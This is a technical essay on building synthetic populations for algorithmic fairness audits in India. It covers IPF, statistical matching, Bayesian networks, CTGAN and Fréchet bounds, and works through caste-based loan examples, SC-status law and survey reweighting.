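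Random drawing avoids the bias but adds noise. The auditor treats each cell's share as a probability and draws people one by one, so a cell that holds 0.4 of a person has a fair chance of being included. If an auditor draws 1,000 applicants from the fitted loan table, which has a DI of 0.35, about 95 percent of such files will have a DI between 0.24 and 0.51. With 100,000 applicants the range narrows to about 0.34 to 0.36, but a larger draw reduces only the noise from drawing, not errors in the seed.

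Huang and Williamson reduced the noise by keeping the whole-number part of each cell and drawing only the remainder. In the loan example, this fixes 24, 175, 275 and 524 people, 998 in all, and leaves two to draw.

For households, the auditor draws whole survey records with probabilities that follow their IPU weights. *Generating a synthetic population of individuals in households* (2012) describes repeating the draw several times and keeping the version that best fits the observed data.

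An auditor of the loan model can often skip this step. If the model always gives the same answer to the same inputs, the auditor can run it once on each combination and weight the decisions by the fitted counts, including fractional ones. The auditor does need complete individuals if a system takes a description of a person as input or depends on the rest of the household.

### Selecting records by trial and error

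Combinatorial optimisation produces whole people from the start. Williamson, Birkin and Rees proposed it in 1998 for areas with fewer people than the survey has records. The program picks a set of survey records to represent the area's residents and compares their totals with the census. It then swaps one record for another and keeps the swap if the fit improves. This process can get stuck, so some versions use simulated annealing, which accepts some swaps that worsen the fit early on.

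According to *Previous Work*, this fit the census tables more closely than Beckman's procedure, whose random draws had made the match less exact. It also uses much less memory, because the program stores a list of records instead of a table of every possible combination.

The score covers only the tables the auditor supplies, which is a drawback for an audit. A set of applicants with 24 documented SC members and a set with 60 would score equally well on the loan example's totals. A search that starts with a random selection from the survey will probably end up fairly close to the survey's pattern, but unlike IPF, the method does not keep the odds ratio fixed.

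### Exact matching with constraints

A newer method needs no survey records. *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling* (Petit and Pachot, 2025) uses constraint programming, in which the user states the rules a solution must satisfy and a general-purpose solver looks for one. Petit and Pachot work for Emotia, a French company that asks language models to answer opinion polls as invented people.

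Each attribute of each person is a variable for the solver to fill in. The method first converts the target percentages into whole numbers by rounding every count down, then assigning the leftover people to the categories that lost the largest fractions. The solver fills the population in batches, keeping the counts as close to the targets as it can. Other rules constrain individuals, such as that nobody under 19 is retired. An Indian auditor could add a rule to exclude SC Muslims, since Muslims cannot legally hold SC status.

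To show why matching matters, Petit and Pachot invent a population of 100,000 with four age groups and four locations. Each person votes for A, votes for B or answers "don't know". They estimate the result from smaller synthetic samples and find that matching the age and location marginals removes almost all the error.

The example could hardly have come out otherwise. Every cell in its table is exactly the product of its marginals, so age and location are independent. For example, the youngest group makes up 35 percent of the population, the first location 20 percent, and the cell for both 7 percent (7,000 people). Each person's chance of voting for A is also the average of one number that depends on age and another that depends on location, so the overall vote depends only on the marginals. It would stay the same even if age and location were strongly linked.

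An audit compares groups, and those comparisons depend on how attributes such as age and location are linked. In this example, 29.5 percent of the youngest group vote for B. If they all lived in the second and third locations, the figure would be 20 percent, though the marginals and the overall result would stay the same. The experiment supports using matched marginals to estimate a national total when influences are additive, but not to compare approval rates between castes.

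Petit and Pachot let the user combine linked attributes into one, such as age by employment, and set a target for each combination. Where no joint statistics exist, they allow the user to assume independence if the user discloses this. In the loan example, that assumption would produce 60 SC applicants with documents and a DI of 1.

They tested the method on the district of Mulhouse in France, with five attributes and three combined tables. It matched everything exactly except age, where the average error was 4.9 percent. The inputs probably conflicted, although they attribute the error to the number of constraints on age. A table of age by municipality already determines the number of people of each age, so if the population matches that table exactly but misses the separate target for age, the two targets must disagree. No method can match contradictory totals, so Indian auditors who combine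 the 2011 census with newer surveys should expect the same problem.

### Empty cells in the seed

IPF works by multiplication, so a cell that starts at zero stays at zero. Suppose the loan auditor had surveyed only 50 people, 10 of them SC. If 12 percent of SC members have documents, there is a 28 percent chance that none of those 10 would have them. The seed might then contain 10 SC respondents, all without documents, and 40 others, 12 with documents and 28 without.

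IPF turns this into 0, 200, 300 and 500. All the totals match, the calculation finishes normally, and DI is 0. Because of one gap in a small survey, the auditor would report that the lender rejects every SC applicant.

Some empty cells are easier to notice because they prevent the totals from matching. For instance, a survey with no SC respondents cannot be scaled up to 200 SC applicants. Csiszár showed that IPF converges if at least one table with the required totals has zeros wherever the seed does. Guo and Bhat note that when IPF does not converge, analysts can stop after a set number of cycles, and that the result is usually reasonably close to the totals.

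Gaps like these become very common as the number of attributes grows. Beckman's largest table crossed six household attributes and had 11,760 cells, of which only 609 were occupied. *Method Improvements*, another chapter of the same thesis, gives an example with eight attributes in which 99.7 percent of cells are empty, although the survey covered combinations of two or three attributes well. Crossing four caste categories, six religions, five wealth groups, five levels of education and six household sizes gives 3,600 cells. An Indian district has about 900 NFHS households, so at least three-quarters of those cells would be empty.

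The usual repair is to put a small number, such as 0.01, in each empty cell. In the loan example, the choice of number determines the result:

| Value placed in the empty cell | Fitted SC applicants with documents | DI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 12.3 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 22.1 | 0.32 |

Adding 0.01 to empty cells lets IPF converge where it otherwise could not, but does almost nothing to represent the missing subgroup. Accounts differ on whether Beckman and his co-authors favoured this fix. Ye and colleagues write that Beckman's team recommended it, while Guo and Bhat write that the team tested it, found it no better than stopping IPF after a set number of cycles, and advised against it.

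Ye and colleagues prefer to borrow the missing share from a larger region. Since the group did not appear in the local sample, they assume it is rare there and cap the borrowed share at the equivalent of one household in the area. They then scale down the other cells so that the total is still 100 percent.

Suppose SC members with documents make up 2.4 percent of people state-wide. Capping this share at one of the 50 survey respondents, or 2 percent, gives about 22 SC applicants with documents and a DI of 0.32, close to the 0.35 from the larger survey. Capping it at one of the 1,000 applicants, or 0.1 percent, gives a DI of only 0.02. Borrowing the state-wide share is better than using an arbitrary constant, but the auditor should base the cap on the size of the survey, because an empty cell is stronger evidence that a group is small when the survey is larger.

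Merging categories also removes empty cells. For example, combining all non-Hindus into one category makes the fit more stable but rules out comparing Muslims with Christians.

Before repairing empty cells, the auditor needs to separate combinations that the survey happened to miss from structural zeros, which cannot occur. *Previous Work* gives girls under ten who have children as an example of a structural zero. Adding 0.01 to every empty cell would also create SC Muslims, so that cell has to stay at zero. If a survey contains people who describe themselves as both SC and Muslim, the auditor should set the cell to zero before fitting to census totals.

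*Animarium* (2026) describes a method that uses no seed. It spreads people as evenly as the known tables allow and gives zero only to combinations that a table or a rule excludes, so no subgroup can disappear because a survey missed it. But where no table links two attributes, the method treats those attributes as unrelated. Given only the loan example's totals, such a method would again put 60 SC applicants among those with documents, and the approval rates would show no gap.

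## Adding attributes that no census table links

A population drawn from survey records has only the attributes the survey covered, so the auditor has to add any others the AI system uses. For example, a population seeded from the National Family Health Survey has no incomes, which the small-loan model needs. Other systems might use phone ownership or medical history.

The auditor takes the missing attribute from a second source and connects the two sources through attributes they share, such as age, sex and occupation. How much of the link between caste and income the synthetic population keeps depends mostly on whether the second source also contains caste.

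### Copying from a similar respondent

Statistical matching gives each invented person a value copied from a survey respondent who resembles them on attributes that both the synthetic population and the survey record. In the simplest version, random hot deck, the auditor groups both files by these attributes and, for each invented person, picks a respondent at random from the matching group. An invented 30-year-old woman who works as a farm labourer might receive the income of a random respondent of the same sex, age band and occupation.

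Suppose the respondents in her group are 20 SC women, who earn 6,000 rupees a month on average, and 80 other women, who average 9,000. If the auditor also matches on caste, the synthetic population keeps the 3,000-rupee gap. If not, synthetic SC women and other women both average 8,400 rupees.

IHDS-II records caste and income, so an auditor who takes incomes from it should match on caste. The auditor can't do this with a source that lacks caste, such as a phone company's customer file. In a small survey, adding caste to the matching variables may leave some groups with no respondents to copy from.

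Predictive mean matching replaces exact groups with a regression that predicts the new attribute for everyone in both files. Each invented person then receives the actual value of the respondent with the closest prediction. Meinfelder and Schaller (2020), in *Data Fusion for Joining Income and Consumption Information*, compared this method with random hot deck on German and French household data. They repeatedly drew two samples of 400 households, deleted different income measures from each, and filled one of the gaps by matching. Two of the separated measures had a true correlation of 0.87. Predictive mean matching gave 0.83 on average, and random hot deck gave 0.57. Random hot deck did no better when it had 3,600 households to copy from.

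Meinfelder and Schaller argue that predictive mean matching did better because it gives more weight to the attributes that predict best. The hot deck also had to group household income, the best linking attribute, into five bands, which probably explains much of why it did worse. Earlier work by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had rated random hot deck highly because it preserved marginals, but accurate marginals don't show whether the joint distribution is right.

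### Drawing from a conditional table

Sometimes the auditor has only a published table that gives the distribution of the new attribute for each value of a linking attribute. The auditor then draws each invented person's value at random from the matching row. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Population Synthesis via Persistent Contrastive Divergence* (2026) includes a table of income by sex in which 17 percent of women and 7 percent of men have no income. If an auditor drew from this table, an invented SC woman would have a 17 percent chance of having no income, the same as any other invented woman.

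This method reproduces only the relationships recorded in the table. A table of income by sex and caste together would capture more of them. Separate tables of income by sex and by caste do not show how income varies across combinations of the two. The auditor could fit both tables with IPF, but any extra disadvantage for SC women would have to come from the seed.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network joins many conditional tables into one model. It consists of a diagram, with arrows from each attribute to those that depend on it, and a table of probabilities for each attribute given the attributes that point to it. The auditor can estimate both from survey records, or choose the arrows by hand and take the probabilities from published tables. To create each synthetic person, the auditor draws a value for every attribute in the order of the arrows.

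Borysov, Rich and Pereira (2018), in *Scalable Population Synthesis with Deep Generative Modeling*, show what an arrow does with three attributes. For the lender, the full model is:

p(occupation) × p(caste | occupation) × p(income | occupation, caste)

Without the arrow from caste to income, the last term becomes p(income | occupation). Caste and income are then linked only through occupation.

Software often removes arrows, because a model with every arrow reproduces the survey, noise included. The software scores each diagram on its fit to the records and subtracts a penalty for each extra parameter. In a small survey, this can remove the link an audit is meant to measure. Suppose 200 respondents do the same kind of work, and 12 of the 40 SC members (30 percent) and 72 of the 160 others (45 percent) earn enough to qualify for a loan. An arrow from caste to income improves the fit, measured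 as log-likelihood, by 1.5. A common penalty is half the natural logarithm of the sample size, here 2.6, so the software drops the arrow and gives both groups a 42 percent chance of qualifying. With 1,000 respondents and the same percentages, the improvement is 7.6 and the penalty is 3.5, so the arrow stays. An auditor who has both attributes in one survey should force the software to keep that arrow.

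IPF keeps the odds ratios of its seed, so *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes* (2026) goes too far in describing it as unable to capture dependencies between attributes. The paper presents Bayesian networks as an advance on IPF, but a network with no arrow from caste to income can capture the dependence between them less well than IPF does.

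NVIDIA used a probabilistic graphical model, the family that includes Bayesian networks, to generate synthetic Americans from selected US census tables and data on name frequencies. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes this model and SDG-PGMs, an open-source tool that builds similar models from published totals. An auditor using such a tool doesn't need individual records, but where no table links two attributes, the link has to come from the model's structure.

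### Conditional generative networks

CTGAN (conditional tabular generative adversarial network) trains two neural networks on a single table of complete rows. A generator turns random numbers into invented rows, and a critic scores how closely they resemble real ones. Training adjusts the generator until the critic can hardly distinguish the two. The generator can then produce any number of rows, and the user can fix the value of one categorical column, for example to generate only SC members.

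*Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2019) introduced CTGAN partly to deal with rare categories. In the paper's datasets, 636 of 1,048 categorical columns had one value in more than 90 percent of rows. A generator can ignore the rare values in such a column without the critic detecting it. During training, CTGAN therefore picks a column at random, then a value from that column with probability proportional to the logarithm of its count. If a survey had 9,900 Hindus and 100 Buddhists, Buddhists would come up a third of the time when CTGAN picked the religion column, instead of 1 percent of the time.

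This helps with rare values in one column but not directly with rare combinations of values. For example, SC women with salaried jobs could be scarce in the training rows even if SC members, women and salaried workers were all common.

CTGAN can approximately reproduce complicated links among the columns of its training table, but it cannot learn a link between columns that never appear in the same table. The choice of conditions can also discard a link that the survey does contain. For example, *SynthPop++* (Neekhra, Kapoor and Gupta, 2023) generated height, weight and illness for synthetic Indians using only age and sex as conditions.

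### Conditional independence

If no source contains both caste and the new attribute, the usual way to fill the gap is to assume conditional independence, which means that the two are unrelated once the linking attributes are known. Let x be caste, y the new attribute and z the linking attributes. The assumption is:

p(x, y, z) = p(z) × p(x | z) × p(y | z)

One source supplies p(x | z) and the other p(y | z), where z is the set of variables they share. Combining them without further information assumes that x and y are independent given z. Random hot deck makes this assumption when it ignores caste within a group, as does a conditional table that omits caste. So does a Bayesian network in which x and y each depend only on z, and so do two CTGANs trained on different surveys and conditioned on the same z.

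Meinfelder and Schaller trace the criticism of this assumption to Sims's 1972 comment on an early matching project. Ramineni and colleagues, who call the formula "Independence Given Overlap", acknowledge that combining two such datasets is ill-posed without an added assumption. The formula implies that p(y | x, z) = p(y | z). Koo, Lim and Sohn (2026) write in *Statistical Matching via Schrödinger Bridge beyond Conditional Independence* that the imported attribute then has no predictive power beyond what z provides.

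If the auditor links caste to income only through occupation, the lender's model will approve Scheduled Caste (SC) workers and other workers in the same occupation at equal rates, apart from random noise. That equality comes from how the auditor built the file, so it is not evidence that the lender treats the two groups equally.

### How much of the link is lost

Covariance measures how strongly two attributes vary together. The law of total covariance splits it into a part within groups of z and a part between them. For any attributes X and Y, averaging over the groups gives:

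E[XY] = E[ Cov(X, Y | Z) + E[X | Z] × E[Y | Z] ]

Subtracting E[X] × E[Y] from both sides gives the law:

Cov(X, Y) = E[ Cov(X, Y | Z) ] + Cov( E[X | Z], E[Y | Z] )

The first term on the right is the average link within groups, which conditional independence sets to zero. The second term remains unchanged because it depends only on the group averages, which the two sources supply correctly.

If X is 1 for SC members and 0 for others, and Y is 1 for people who use the internet, the covariance converts directly into a difference in rates:

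P(online | SC) − P(online | others) = Cov(X, Y) / ( P(SC) × (1 − P(SC)) )

Whatever share of the covariance disappears, the same share of the gap disappears with it.

### An example with two districts

Suppose an auditor studies a lender that accepts applications only through a website. District A has 500 adults, of whom 30 percent are SC and 20 percent are online. District B also has 500, of whom 10 percent are SC and 60 percent are online. The census gives the SC shares and a phone company gives the internet shares, so the only linking attribute is district. (All the figures are invented.)

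| | SC adults online | Other adults online |
|---|---|---|
| District A, linked through district | 30 of 150 (20%) | 70 of 350 (20%) |
| District B, linked through district | 30 of 50 (60%) | 270 of 450 (60%) |
| Both, linked through district | 60 of 200 (30%) | 340 of 800 (42.5%) |
| District A, truth | 15 of 150 (10%) | 85 of 350 (24.3%) |
| District B, truth | 20 of 50 (40%) | 280 of 450 (62.2%) |
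| Both, truth | 35 of 200 (17.5%) | 365 of 800 (45.6%) |

The synthetic population has a gap of 12.5 percentage points between SC and other adults, while the true gap is 28 points. The true covariance is −0.045, of which −0.020 is between districts and −0.025 is within them. Linking through district keeps only the between-district part, which is 44 percent of the total. If the lender approved everyone who could reach its website, DI would be 0.71 in the synthetic population and 0.38 in reality.

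The synthetic population can also show a gap where none exists. Suppose 40 SC adults were online in each district, while the district totals stayed the same. The true rate would then be 40 percent for both SC and other adults, but the synthetic population would still show a 12.5-point gap. No one could detect this error from the two sources. The sociologists Duncan and Davis used a numerical example to make the same general point in 1953, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recounts.

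Similar errors occur in real data. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, Wu and Xiao (2026) used a 2019 US survey that asked the same people about credit-card debt, car loans and investments. In the survey, 28.0 percent of people had both credit-card debt and a car loan, but an estimate that linked the two debts only through investment ownership gave 21.2 percent.

### When the assumption does no harm

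The assumption does not distort comparisons between groups defined by z. In the example, the synthetic population has the correct share of adults online in each district, 20 percent in A and 60 percent in B, so an audit of regional differences in internet access would be sound. The overall share, 40 percent, is also correct.

The assumption is also harmless if z explains the whole link. If SC adults were less often online only because they had lower incomes, and both sources contained income, then matching on income would recover the full gap. This was nearly the case in the European test, where household income was a linking attribute and correlated at 0.97 with the measure that Meinfelder and Schaller imported, so the assumption itself did little damage. The Indian census lacks income, so an auditor who links through it has no equivalent linking attribute.

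Age, sex and occupation can be much weaker links. Fosdick, De Yoreo and Reiter (2015), in *Categorical Data Fusion Using Auxiliary Information*, tested this by splitting a survey of American readers into two files. They deleted e-book reader ownership from one and weekly reading hours from the other, and kept age, gender, work status and income in both. In the full data, 3.7 percent of people owned an e-book reader but read for less than an hour a week. The figure would be 7.9 percent if ownership and reading time were unrelated. Their model estimated 7.7 percent from the two separate files, so it recovered almost none of the relationship from the four shared attributes.

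A different method would not have helped much. The model sorts people into hidden classes and does not strictly assume conditional independence, but it put about 319 of 3,567 people in the wrong combination of age, gender, ownership and reading time, compared with 315 for exact statistical matching on all four linking attributes.

### Better links and joint records

A better linking attribute moves part of the association from within groups to between groups, where it survives. Suppose both sources in the district example also show who finished secondary school:

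| | Finished school | Online, finished | Online, did not finish | SC adults who finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 200 of 500 | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 of 300 (6.7%) | 30 of 150 |
| District B | 300 of 500 | 240 of 300 (80%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 20 of 50 |

Linking through district and schooling puts 20 SC adults online in district A (40 percent of 30 plus 6.7 percent of 120) and 25 in district B. That is 22.5 percent of all SC adults, against 44.4 percent of others. The gap is now 22 points instead of 12.5, so adding schooling to the link recovers 60 percent of the part of the gap that was lost.

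Adding linking attributes usually reduces the error, but it increases the error if the new attribute accounts for a link in the opposite direction from the one that remains. Each added attribute also leaves fewer respondents in each group to copy from.

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) studies lenders whose files contain decisions but not race. US analysts often link such files to the census through surname and address. The paper proves that, except under unrealistically strong conditions, analysts cannot determine the gap between racial groups from the two datasets. Stronger linking attributes reduce the uncertainty but do not remove it.

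The most direct remedy is a small sample of people for whom both attributes are known, which Fosdick and colleagues call "glue". After they added 1,784 records with both e-book ownership and reading hours, along with age and gender, their estimate fell from 7.7 to 4.2 percent, close to the true 3.7. The test was favourable because the extra records came from the same survey.

A sample from another source may not represent the population. When Fosdick and colleagues worked with an online polling company on a similar project, more than 60 percent of the company's respondents were 55 or older, compared with 30 percent in the main surveys. They therefore used the poll only to estimate how people discovered new books, given their age and favourite authors, and checked that the resulting totals agreed with the main survey. An Indian auditor could use a poll the same way to link caste to income,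 but an online poll would be useless for linking caste to internet use, since everyone who answered would be online.

Without joint records, an auditor can only replace conditional independence with another assumption. Koo and colleagues start from the conditionally independent population and shift it towards pairs of values that tend to occur with similar linking attributes. In the district example, SC adults and people who are offline are both concentrated in district A, so the method would also make SC adults more likely to be offline within each district, which moves the result towards the true 28-point gap. If the true gap were zero, as in the variant with 40 SC adults online in each district, the same shift would increase the error. Koo and colleagues prove that their method can recover the exact joint distribution for normally distributed data, but only if the link within groups runs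 in the same direction as the link through z. An auditor cannot tell from the two separate files whether it does.

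## Why matched marginals leave subgroups undetermined

In the two-district example, the synthetic population had the right numbers of SC adults and internet users in each district, but the wrong gap in internet use between castes. The same can happen with any population fitted to known totals. Marginals rule out some joint distributions, but usually many others fit them equally well. The feasible set is all the joint distributions that agree with an auditor's marginals. A synthetic population that matches the marginals is one member of that set, and which one depends on the seed and the fitting method. Ramineni and colleagues instead compute fairness scores across the whole set.

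### How far two totals restrict their overlap

Suppose a share a of the population belongs to some group and a share b has some attribute. The share p of people who are in the group and also have the attribute must satisfy

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ p ≤ min(a, b)

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, and the overlap can take any value between them. The upper limit is the smaller of the two shares, because the overlap can't be larger than either one. If the shares add up to more than 1, they must overlap by at least the excess, so the excess is the lower limit, and otherwise the lower limit is zero.

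For the 1,000 loan applicants, 200 of them SC and 300 with documents, a is 0.2 and b is 0.3. The overlap can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.2, so anywhere from none to all of the 200 SC applicants may have documents. If the lender approves everyone with documents and nobody else, the results are:

| SC applicants with documents | Approval rate, SC | Approval rate, others | DI |
|---|---|---|---|
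| 0 (lower bound) | 0% | 37.5% | 0 |
| 24 (IPF with the survey as seed) | 12% | 34.5% | 0.35 |
| 60 (no link assumed) | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| 200 (upper bound) | 100% | 12.5% | 8 |

All four populations match the known totals perfectly. An exact solver such as the one Petit and Pachot built would accept any of them.

The bounds are tighter when nearly everyone has the attribute. If 950 of the 1,000 applicants had documents, at least 150 of the SC applicants would have them, and DI would lie between 0.75 and 1.07. The two totals determine the overlap exactly only if either the attribute or the group covers everyone or no one.

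Marginals restrict rates least within small groups, which are usually the groups an audit is meant to protect. If a group's share is no larger than b and no larger than 1 − b, the rate within the group can be anything from 0 to 100 percent. SC members were 16.6 percent of Indians in 2011, so national totals limit how common an attribute can be among them only if fewer than 16.6 percent or more than 83.4 percent of all Indians have it. The same totals restrict the majority much more. In the loan example, between 12.5 and 37.5 percent of the other applicants have documents.

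Totals for smaller areas narrow the range somewhat. In the two-district example, the combined totals allow any number of the 200 SC adults to be online. But only 100 people in district A are online, so at most 100 of its 150 SC adults can be. Adding the 50 SC adults in district B gives a maximum of 150, or 75 percent. The true figure was 17.5 percent, so the range is still too wide to be of much use.

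### Matching every pair of attributes is not enough

An auditor could try to remove this freedom by fitting to tables that combine attributes in pairs. With caste, sex and smartphone ownership, there are three such tables: caste by sex, caste by smartphone and sex by smartphone. Suppose 800 people are spread evenly over the eight combinations, with 100 in each. The auditor can then add a number E to some cells and subtract it from others in a checkerboard pattern:

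| | Smartphone | No smartphone |
|---|---|---|
| SC women | 100 + E | 100 − E |
| SC men | 100 − E | 100 + E |
| Other women | 100 − E | 100 + E |
| Other men | 100 + E | 100 − E |

Every entry in the three two-way tables is the sum of one cell with +E and one with −E, so E cancels. For example, the number of SC members with smartphones is (100 + E) + (100 − E), which is always 200. As E varies from −100 to 100, the share of SC women with a smartphone goes from 0 to 100 percent, while all three tables stay the same.

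Suppose E is −100 and a lender approves smartphone owners and nobody else. It approves 50 percent of both SC members and others, and 50 percent of both women and men. DI is 1 for caste and 1 for sex, so the lender passes both audits even though it rejects every SC woman.

The equal cells keep the arithmetic short, but the result doesn't depend on them. Take 1,000 people, of whom 80 are SC women, 80 SC men, 420 other women and 420 other men. Suppose the two-way tables show that 40 percent of SC members own a smartphone, against 58 percent of others, and 45 percent of women, against 65 percent of men. The number of SC women who own one can still vary widely:

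| | Fewest SC women | Most SC women |
|---|---|---|
| SC women with a smartphone | 0 of 80 (0%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| SC men | 64 of 80 (80%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |
| Other women | 225 of 420 (54%) | 161 of 420 (38%) |
| Other men | 261 of 420 (62%) | 325 of 420 (77%) |

An audit of the same lender on any of these populations would correctly give a DI of 0.69 for both caste and sex, but the DI for SC women could be almost anything.

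Neither extreme is likely in a real population, but a milder version is plausible. Families that can afford only one phone may give it to a man, and a larger share of SC families than of other families may be in that position. SC women would then own fewer phones than an auditor would guess from the separate gaps for caste and sex.

IPF's result here depends on the seed. With a seed of ones and the equal-sized groups, it gives E = 0, so half of each subgroup owns a smartphone and the audit finds no disadvantage for SC women. With a survey as the seed, IPF preserves the survey's ratio between the odds ratio of sex and smartphone ownership among SC members and the same odds ratio among others. The two-way tables contain no information about that ratio, so any error in the survey's ratio carries over in full.

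Matching larger tables leaves the same problem in combinations of more attributes. If an auditor matches every three-way table, a similar checkerboard can still change the shares of four-way combinations, such as SC women in rural areas who own smartphones. The remaining freedom also grows quickly as attributes are added. A joint distribution of ten yes-or-no attributes has 1,023 degrees of freedom, and all the two-way tables together remove only 55 of them.

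### SC Muslims, a combination that the law excludes

Sometimes a fact from outside the tables determines a cell's value. In the 2011 census, 16.6 percent of India's 1.21 billion people were SC and 14.2 percent were Muslim. If an auditor treats caste and religion as independent, the synthetic population will contain about 28.5 million SC Muslims (0.166 × 0.142 × 1.21 billion). The Fréchet bounds allow any number from zero to 172 million. The correct number is zero, because the Constitution (Scheduled Castes) Order of 1950, as later amended, limits SC status to Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists.

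Those invented people can distort an audit. Suppose a system screens applicants for a scholarship reserved for SC students, and it correctly checks religion as well as caste. It would reject all the synthetic SC Muslims, and the auditor would report that it discriminates against Muslims within the SC group. But the system would be applying the law, and no real applicant could officially be both SC and Muslim.

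Deleting the SC Muslims after fitting lowers the SC share from 16.6 to 14.6 percent and the Muslim share from 14.2 to 12.1 percent, so the population no longer matches the census. If the auditor instead sets the seed cells for SC members of Islam and the other excluded religions to zero before fitting, IPF assigns all SC members to the three religions that allow the status. About 82 percent of Indians belong to those religions, so the SC share among them comes out at about 20 percent.

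The Supreme Court confirmed the rule twice in 2026. In March it held that a man who had become a Christian and worked as a pastor for more than a decade could not claim SC status. In July it dismissed a request to review that judgment (IANS, *SC dismisses review plea against ruling denying SC status to practising Christian*, 2026). The second case involved a man from Tamil Nadu, born to Hindu parents, who converted to Islam and asked the state to recognise him as a member of the Labbai, a Muslim community (Mishra, *The Secretary To Government vs Sameer Ahamed N*, 2026). The court upheld a decision striking down a state order that let converts claim Backward Class Muslim status, and it repeated the limit on SC status, according to Choudhury, in *Person who converts from Hinduism to Islam can't claim Backward Class Muslim*.

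The October judgment leaves some combinations of Islam and a disadvantaged category possible. It concerns people who convert, and many communities that have long been Muslim are on official OBC lists. ST members may follow any religion. An auditor should therefore set SC Muslims to zero but keep OBC Muslims and ST Muslims in the population.

The rule could also change. By June 2026 a commission under K G Balakrishnan, a former chief justice, had prepared a report on whether Dalits who convert should have SC status, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhra Jyothy (2026). If Parliament extended the status to converts, an auditor would have to remove the zero and find a new source for the size of the group.

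The zero also applies to a legal status, not to caste as people live it. Families from Dalit communities don't necessarily escape caste prejudice by changing religion. Shekhar and Sridhar (2026), in *Exclusion of Dalit converts from Scheduled Caste status revives constitutional dilemma*, ask whether the law can deny such people protection from caste discrimination because they converted. An audit of a language model for prejudice against Dalits should include Dalit Muslims and Dalit Christians, so the synthetic population needs separate attributes for official SC status and community background, but no census total exists for community background.

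Structural zeros determine few of the cells that matter to an audit. No law prevents an SC woman from owning a smartphone or an SC applicant from having a payslip, so the auditor needs survey data for those combinations.

### Four people in the key cell

In the loan example, the survey narrows the possible DI from a range of 0 to 8 to a single estimate of 0.35. But only four of the 200 respondents are SC and have documents, so sampling error in the survey's odds ratio could by itself put DI anywhere from 0.13 to 0.83.

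The usual approximate 95 percent interval for an odds ratio is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale:

log(odds ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + 1/n₄)

The n's are the four counts in the table. Here the calculation is

−1.35 ± 1.96 × √(1/4 + 1/36 + 1/48 + 1/112) = −1.35 ± 1.09

This gives odds ratios from 0.087 to 0.769. The cell with four people contributes 81 percent of the sum under the square root, so the width of this range depends much more on that cell than on the other 196 respondents.

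To turn these limits into approval rates, let x be the number of SC applicants with documents after fitting. The known totals determine the other three cells, so x must satisfy

x × (500 + x) / ((200 − x) × (300 − x)) = odds ratio

Solving gives a lower limit of 9.5 applicants and an upper limit of 51.5, which set the two ends of the DI range. The survey is therefore compatible both with a lender that almost never approves SC applicants and with one that meets the conventional DI threshold of 0.8.

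A larger survey with the same percentages would give a narrower range:

| Respondents | SC respondents with documents | 95 percent interval for DI |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 0.13 to 0.83 |
| 800 | 16 | 0.22 to 0.55 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.29 to 0.42 |

An auditor who commissions a survey can narrow the interval without paying for more interviews by oversampling SC respondents. With 100 SC respondents and 100 others instead of 40 and 160, the expected count in the key cell rises from 4 to 10, and the interval narrows to 0.17 to 0.66. Oversampling does not distort the result because IPF restores the correct SC total, and the odds ratio does not depend on how many people of each caste the auditor interviews.

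These intervals assume a simple random sample, so they would be wider for a clustered survey. Estimates for smaller subgroups are much less certain. If only one of the four SC respondents with documents is a woman, that cell alone makes an odds ratio for SC women uncertain by a factor of about seven in either direction, and the approximation becomes poor.

### When a survey misses the poor

The interval covers only chance variation in who was interviewed. It takes no account of people whom interviewers systematically miss.

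In the first loan example, DI was 0.75 because SC applicants more often had casual work. Suppose a survey reaches every salaried worker but only half of the casual workers in each caste group. After an auditor corrects the caste totals, 43 percent of SC applicants in the synthetic population have casual work, but the true figure is 60 percent. DI rises to 0.81, and the model passes the 0.8 threshold.

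Here the survey's odds ratio is still correct, so also fitting to the total number of casual workers would fix the error. The auditor can do that because the census records type of work. The census has no total for income, so the auditor has to fix errors in income indirectly, through attributes related to it.

Economists have tested such indirect repairs in India, in a dispute about poverty. The government withheld the results of its 2017–18 consumption survey, which left researchers without official figures after 2011–12. The private Centre for Monitoring Indian Economy (CMIE) runs the Consumer Pyramids Household Survey (CPHS), a panel of about 174,000 households. But the CPHS misses many poor people. In its 2018 data, 2 percent of adults had no formal education, compared with 17 percent in the PLFS. In its 2019 data, 95 percent of homes in Bihar had televisions, compared with 35 percent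 in the NFHS.

In *Poverty in India Has Declined over the Last Decade* (2022), Sinha Roy and van der Weide tried to correct the survey by reweighting its households. They matched the averages of attributes such as caste, religion, education, household size and assets to the NFHS, then matched work and other attributes to the PLFS, separately for the rural and urban parts of each state. Their method, maximum entropy, changes the original weights as little as possible while meeting these targets. It is closely related to IPF, which also stays as close as possible to its starting table. They estimated that the share of Indians living on less than $1.90 a day fell from 22.5 percent in 2011 to 10.2 percent in 2019. A review for the Center for Global Development welcomed the paper for ending a decade in which researchers had known little about India's poor.

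### Testing the repair on deliberately damaged surveys

In *Weighty Evidence*, Drèze and Somanchi (2024) questioned whether the correction was strong enough. They describe their simulations in an article for Ideas for India. They treated the 2017–18 PLFS as the whole population, so that they knew the true poverty rate, which was 47 percent on an Indian poverty line. They then removed poor households in four ways. They ran the three methods that involved chance 100 times each, and the fourth, which removed a fixed set of households, once, for a total of 301 samples. They reweighted each sample to restore the true averages for caste, religion, type of work, age, education and household size.

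| Households removed | Poverty rate in damaged sample | After reweighting | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the poorest 40 percent | 31% | 34% | 19% |
| 70, 50 and 30 percent of the three poorest tenths | 35% | 37% | 17% |
| All of the poorest tenth | 39% | 41% | 25% |
| Half of the poorest 40 percent, then more from disadvantaged groups | 27% | 33% | 30% |

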